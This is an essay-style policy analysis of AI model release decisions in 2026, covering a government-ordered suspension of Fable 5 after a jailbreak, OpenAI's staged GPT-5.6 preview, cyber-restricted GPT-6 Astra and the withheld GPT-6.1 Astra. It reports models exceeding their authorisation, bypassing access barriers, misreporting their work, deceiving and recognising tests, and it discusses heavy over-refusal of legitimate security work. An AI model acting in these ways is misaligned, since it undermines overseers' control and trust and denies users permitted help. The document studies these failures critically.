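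CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which unlock many kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Human testers continued the search during the preview. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it also wanted to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

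A group of 20 is small for that purpose. If a safeguard caused serious trouble for one customer in 100, the chance of finding at least one such customer in the group would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Axios' account of the government's decision mentions testing and meetings but no changes to the models. If there were none, the preview gave officials more confidence in GPT-5.6 without making it any safer. That can still justify a 13-day delay, since a test that finds nothing wrong is still informative. But no one has published which results would have led the government to ask for a longer delay, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the test was.

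OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step towards wider release but said such a process should not become the "long-term default". It objected that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, partners abroad and cyber defenders. Defenders outside the preview group lost time they could have spent finding flaws in their own systems. That time was the main benefit of early access under Project Glasswing.

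### Arriving late and being taken away

Customers left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could keep using what they already had, and missed only the new model's improvements for those 13 days. Customers who had moved work to Fable 5 had to find a substitute within hours, and then decide whether to trust Fable 5 again.

Suppose a company gains $1,000 a day from using a better model. A 13-day delay in the release costs it $13,000. If the developer instead withdraws the model for 13 days after the company has adopted it, the company loses the same $13,000 and also pays, say, $8,000 to switch to a substitute in a hurry and $4,000 to test the model when it returns, for a total of $25,000.

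The company may also start paying to keep a second supplier ready. If this costs $5,000 a year and a sudden withdrawal without a backup costs $50,000, the backup is worth having once the yearly chance of a withdrawal exceeds 10%. Every customer that reasons this way pays each year, even if the government never acts again.

The order did far less damage than it would have a year later, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few companies can have rebuilt important systems around it in that time, and Anthropic's other models remained available.

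*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that when Fable 5 came back, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Others objected that they would soon have to pay extra to use it. Anthropic extended subscribers' full access to 12 July. It had admitted during the suspension that many users already found the safeguards too broad, so the government was not responsible for every complaint. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

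Companies excluded from the GPT-5.6 preview had a different grievance, that some competitors might have been let in. Critics told Fortune that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

### Building the capacity to act

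Governments also have reason to keep their options open while they learn about AI. LawAI researcher Bullock (2026) made this case on 6 July, calling the approach "radical optionality", an idea he developed with Christoph Winter. Nobody knows when very advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, so strict rules now could sacrifice benefits for nothing. But a government that waits without preparing may be unable to respond competently when it has to.

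Bullock therefore separates building the capacity to regulate from using it. He thinks governments should start with measures that do little to hinder innovation, such as protection for whistleblowers, reporting requirements and better ways to share sensitive information between agencies. They should also make it easier to hire experts. He points out that the UK's AI Security Institute receives ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. He would also encourage better security at AI companies and more organisations able to test models.

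The events of June support much of this. Sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said the government was struggling to keep up with the technology and had hastily used a blunt instrument. An agency with enough staff could have tried Amazon's prompts on several other models before sending the letter. If it had gotten the results Anthropic reports, it might have asked for a better classifier and left Fable 5 online.

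But testing capacity alone would not have been enough. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government helped test the model's safeguards before launch. Yet nobody had decided how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic thinks no developer can prevent every jailbreak. A standard that required complete resistance would therefore stop all releases, and under a vaguer standard a developer could not know whether it had passed.

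Bullock acknowledges that libertarians will distrust new powers, however firmly a government promises to save them for later. He compares this to handing officials a hammer and hoping they don't start imagining nails. One reader of his essay added that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem. Decision-makers may also weigh the costs badly. Suppose two weeks of access to a new model are worth $500 million to its users, and a delay might prevent an attack costing $10 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing the attack. Officials who expect blame for an attack but little credit for a prompt release might count only a tenth of the users' loss, and so hold the model back when that chance is as low as 0.5%. Developers that bear little of the harm from an accident are biased toward releasing too soon.

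The government's flexibility also creates uncertainty for developers. If a review is equally likely to take two weeks or ten, a developer that rents computers to serve its customers from week two, at $10 million a week, wastes $40 million on average. If every review took six weeks, the average delay would be the same, but the developer could rent the computers from week six and waste nothing. A government can spare developers this cost and keep most of its options by fixing the length of a review and publishing what it will test.

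Anthropic asked for something close to this in June. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. In November, Amodei included such a power in his principles for legislation.

### Whether a staged plan helped

OpenAI adapted more easily, mainly because it had not yet launched. It had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable 5 order, and it already thought a phased release was sensible because tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. When the request came, it could release the model to a small group first without taking anything away from existing customers. Altman had hoped for general release within a couple of weeks, and it happened in 13 days. Staging therefore helped, although OpenAI no longer fully controlled who took part or when the stage ended.

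Anthropic's staging protected it much less. It had spent two months working with selected partners on Mythos Preview and released Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations, but the order covered Mythos 5 anyway. The limited version did help Anthropic recover, since the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again five days before Fable 5 returned to the public. Anthropic had offered both models only as hosted services, so it could suspend them within hours and add the new classifier to Fable 5 before restoring public access.

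A short partner-only release of Fable 5 itself might have helped more. Amazon was already a Glasswing partner, and if its researchers had received the model two weeks before the public, they might have found the jailbreak in time for Anthropic to fix it before launch.

In June 2026, waiting for clearer rules would have meant holding a finished model until at least August, with no assurance that the government's framework would settle the matter. Anthropic learned what the government would not accept only by releasing Fable 5, which was then withdrawn. OpenAI found out by showing GPT-5.6 to officials before releasing it, which led to a 13-day delay.

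## GPT-6 Astra: a public model with some abilities withheld

After limiting who could use GPT-5.6 in the first stage of its release, OpenAI mainly limited what its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, would do for most people. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

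Over the next eleven weeks OpenAI made three more release decisions about the same family of models:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who received it | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, then paying customers, with advanced cyber work kept for approved users | Critical cyber ability |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | It exceeded its authority and reported its work poorly |
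| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected security customers | To help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying customers at once, with stricter cyber limits | Better results at lower cost |

### What the public version refuses

OpenAI limited who could use GPT-6 Astra only briefly. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers were due to follow within days.

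The limits on ability lasted longer. The public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but it refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that a flaw is real). Defenders need these demonstrations too, because a maintainer with a long list of reported flaws wants to know which ones an attacker could use.

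OpenAI therefore offers fuller access through Daybreak, its programme for approved security professionals. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as finding flaws, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red provides models trained for security work, which customers can use to test exploits. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue.

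OpenAI also trained Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The company can presumably flag or unflag a subscriber without retraining the model.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without its production safeguards, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version is therefore restricted, and the underlying model can do much more than its users can access.

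### A finished model held back

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

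Customers would have noticed that GPT-6.1 Astra showed less "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain describes a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. The two are hard to separate in training because a model that tries another route when a tool fails will finish more jobs, but the same persistence can lead it to bypass a deliberate barrier.

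GPT-6 Astra, the model that 6.1 had to match, had done fairly well on this point. OpenAI tested how its models reacted when a warning or an access error blocked them. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra's training could not have included it. However, Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

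Eight days earlier, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models because of an incident involving a different model. It held back 6.1, which it was about to sell, because of what it found in testing. That makes the decision closer to a planned decision point than most of the year's other stops.

OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, and didn't tell ITPro whether it would keep testing 6.1 internally. It reportedly kept the pretrained base model for further training, and it sold a smaller model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, so it didn't abandon all the work behind the unreleased model.

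GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the announcement. Since 6.1 had been due in October, the delay was between 17 and 47 days. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, which made the delay much cheaper for OpenAI. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a week from its current model and an update would raise that by 5%. Holding the update back for seven weeks would cost $35 million. If the developer had no earlier model to sell, the same delay would cost $735 million.

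OpenAI may have lost more than the improvement itself, because its rivals did not wait. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a lower introductory price, overtook it on a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

### A fuller version for vetted users

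OpenAI's specialised security models lagged behind its general ones for a time. OpenAI's documentation page *Daybreak Red* shows that the Red tier still used GPT-5.6 Cyber by default in September, after GPT-6 Astra came out. GPT-6 Cyber closed this gap. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find flaws, test how attackers could use them and help write fixes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

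On 5 November OpenAI gave the new model to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest of the tier over the following weeks. On the same day, NDTV reports, it opened the weaker GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in Daybreak Red.

OpenAI also added identity and account checks and more monitoring for work outside a customer's authorisation. One test gave each model an opportunity to attack a service outside its assignment. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that, without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Failures fell from about 1 in 18 runs to 1 in 1,400. If the test is a fair guide to real work, this is a good reason to give the newer model to more people.

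OpenAI reports that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, confirmed that the model had found serious flaws even after Mozilla had hardened the browser with several earlier generations of AI models.

The model also reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and produced working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system. According to NDTV, 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch figure of $1.2 million for the cost of the search, or about $1,300 for each exploited flaw.

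Accounts differ on how many of these flaws had been fixed. The Vanguard USA cites a CyberScoop report that the software's owners had patched them all. But Help Net Security says Mozilla had released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, and ETV Bharat says OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches while work on other fixes continued. The second account is more plausible, given how slowly open-source maintainers worked through Anthropic's reports.

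OpenAI researchers produced the best-known of these results. They show what the withheld abilities can do, but they are weaker evidence for giving vetted customers access, because a developer can scan other people's software itself and send the findings to its owners. There is less evidence about what customers achieved. OpenAI says security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using GPT-6 Cyber. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested it in a mock power plant, where it found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software. OpenAI refined its safeguards after those tests.

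### What the limits cost legitimate users

Many defenders were already facing high refusal rates from the leading models before Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported these figures and noted that a model this cautious might also refuse someone who only wants to find and patch a flaw.

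There seems to be no published figure for how often that happens. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but this result is for sensitive topics in general, not security work specifically.

The missing figure matters because most people who ask about security are probably not attackers. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them malicious. If it refuses 91.5% of the malicious requests instead of 59%, it stops about 16 more. But if its wrongful refusal rate rises by two percentage points, it also turns away 19 more of the 950 legitimate requests. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile, since one serious attack can do more damage than 19 wrongful refusals, but judging it requires both refusal rates.

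OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Cyber come closest to measuring the effect of withholding these abilities. In a test of exploiting systems remotely, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test had about 20. Even approved defenders therefore couldn't use Astra for this kind of work. However, OpenAI deliberately reserves exploit testing for Daybreak Red, so the result mostly confirms that Astra follows this restriction. It doesn't measure how often Astra wrongly refuses work that Blue members are allowed to do.

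In another test, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the weaknesses in a set of websites and Astra found 32%. Refusals can explain only part of that gap, because OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber is better at most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. This suggests that GPT-6 Cyber's additional training also helped. To get the same results, a public user would need both permission and a different model.

GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at most things, including exploiting browser flaws. In an internal test based on flaws disclosed between June and August, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits for users without special access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company admits that these limits hinder some legitimate research and make the 6.2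 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber tasks. OpenAI doesn't appear to have quantified the loss.

The tightening also affected some approved defenders. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's plan to offer reduced cyber refusals at launch only to the smaller group approved for Daybreak Red. The 6.2 models were also easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals for high-risk requests. The restrictions on legitimate users were therefore partly due to a weakness that better training might have avoided, rather than to the models' greater ability.

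Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Hugging Face had turned to open-weight models for a similar reason in July. The size of the disadvantage depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. OpenAI's restrictions also protect less if the public can get similar help from other hosted models. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, below the 54.8% of Google's publicly available Gemini 4 Carbon, though the two companies may have run the test differently.

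### Whether GPT-6.2 fixed the faults

GPT-6.2 Astra reached subscribers on the day it launched, without the short business-only stage that its predecessor had. By then OpenAI had two more months of experience with a model of this class. It promoted the new version mainly on quality and price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a score 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 62, compared with about 57 for GPT-6 Astra, and found that the cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00.

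There is much less evidence about the faults that stopped 6.1. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the 6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving long tasks with tools. If 6.1 was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority, this suggests that OpenAI corrected much of the problem. But OpenAI compared the 6.2 models with GPT-6 Astra, not 6.1, and no detailed scores for 6.1 seem to be public.

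The 6.2 models did worse on the second fault, as they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI had held back 6.1 partly because of how it described its work to users, so the new model had at least a related problem. The company says it is investigating the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it, which makes its good results less reassuring. thezvi argues that similar scores on such tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as the models improve.

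There is a good case that the decision point worked. The day before its developer conference, OpenAI gave up a finished flagship because of its own test results, even though the model had a real advantage for customers. Adner and Levinthal doubted that firms would stop a project when they could redirect it instead. OpenAI did both. It cancelled the product and reportedly kept using the underlying model. Its customers got a better and cheaper model within two months.

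A sceptic would say that a fast product cycle slipped by a few weeks. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after the public release of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, so skipping a version lengthened the gap between major releases by only 19 days. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The replacement arrived just before Anthropic's stock-market debut (Bloomberg, 2026), when a longer wait would have been awkward.

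The sceptic is probably right that OpenAI gave up little, but a small sacrifice can still prevent harm if the alternative is to put an unreliable agent on a great many computers. It is harder to tell whether 6.2 met the standard that 6.1 had failed or OpenAI relaxed the standard, because the company never published it. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by releasing both models' scores on the same tests of authority and honest reporting, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.
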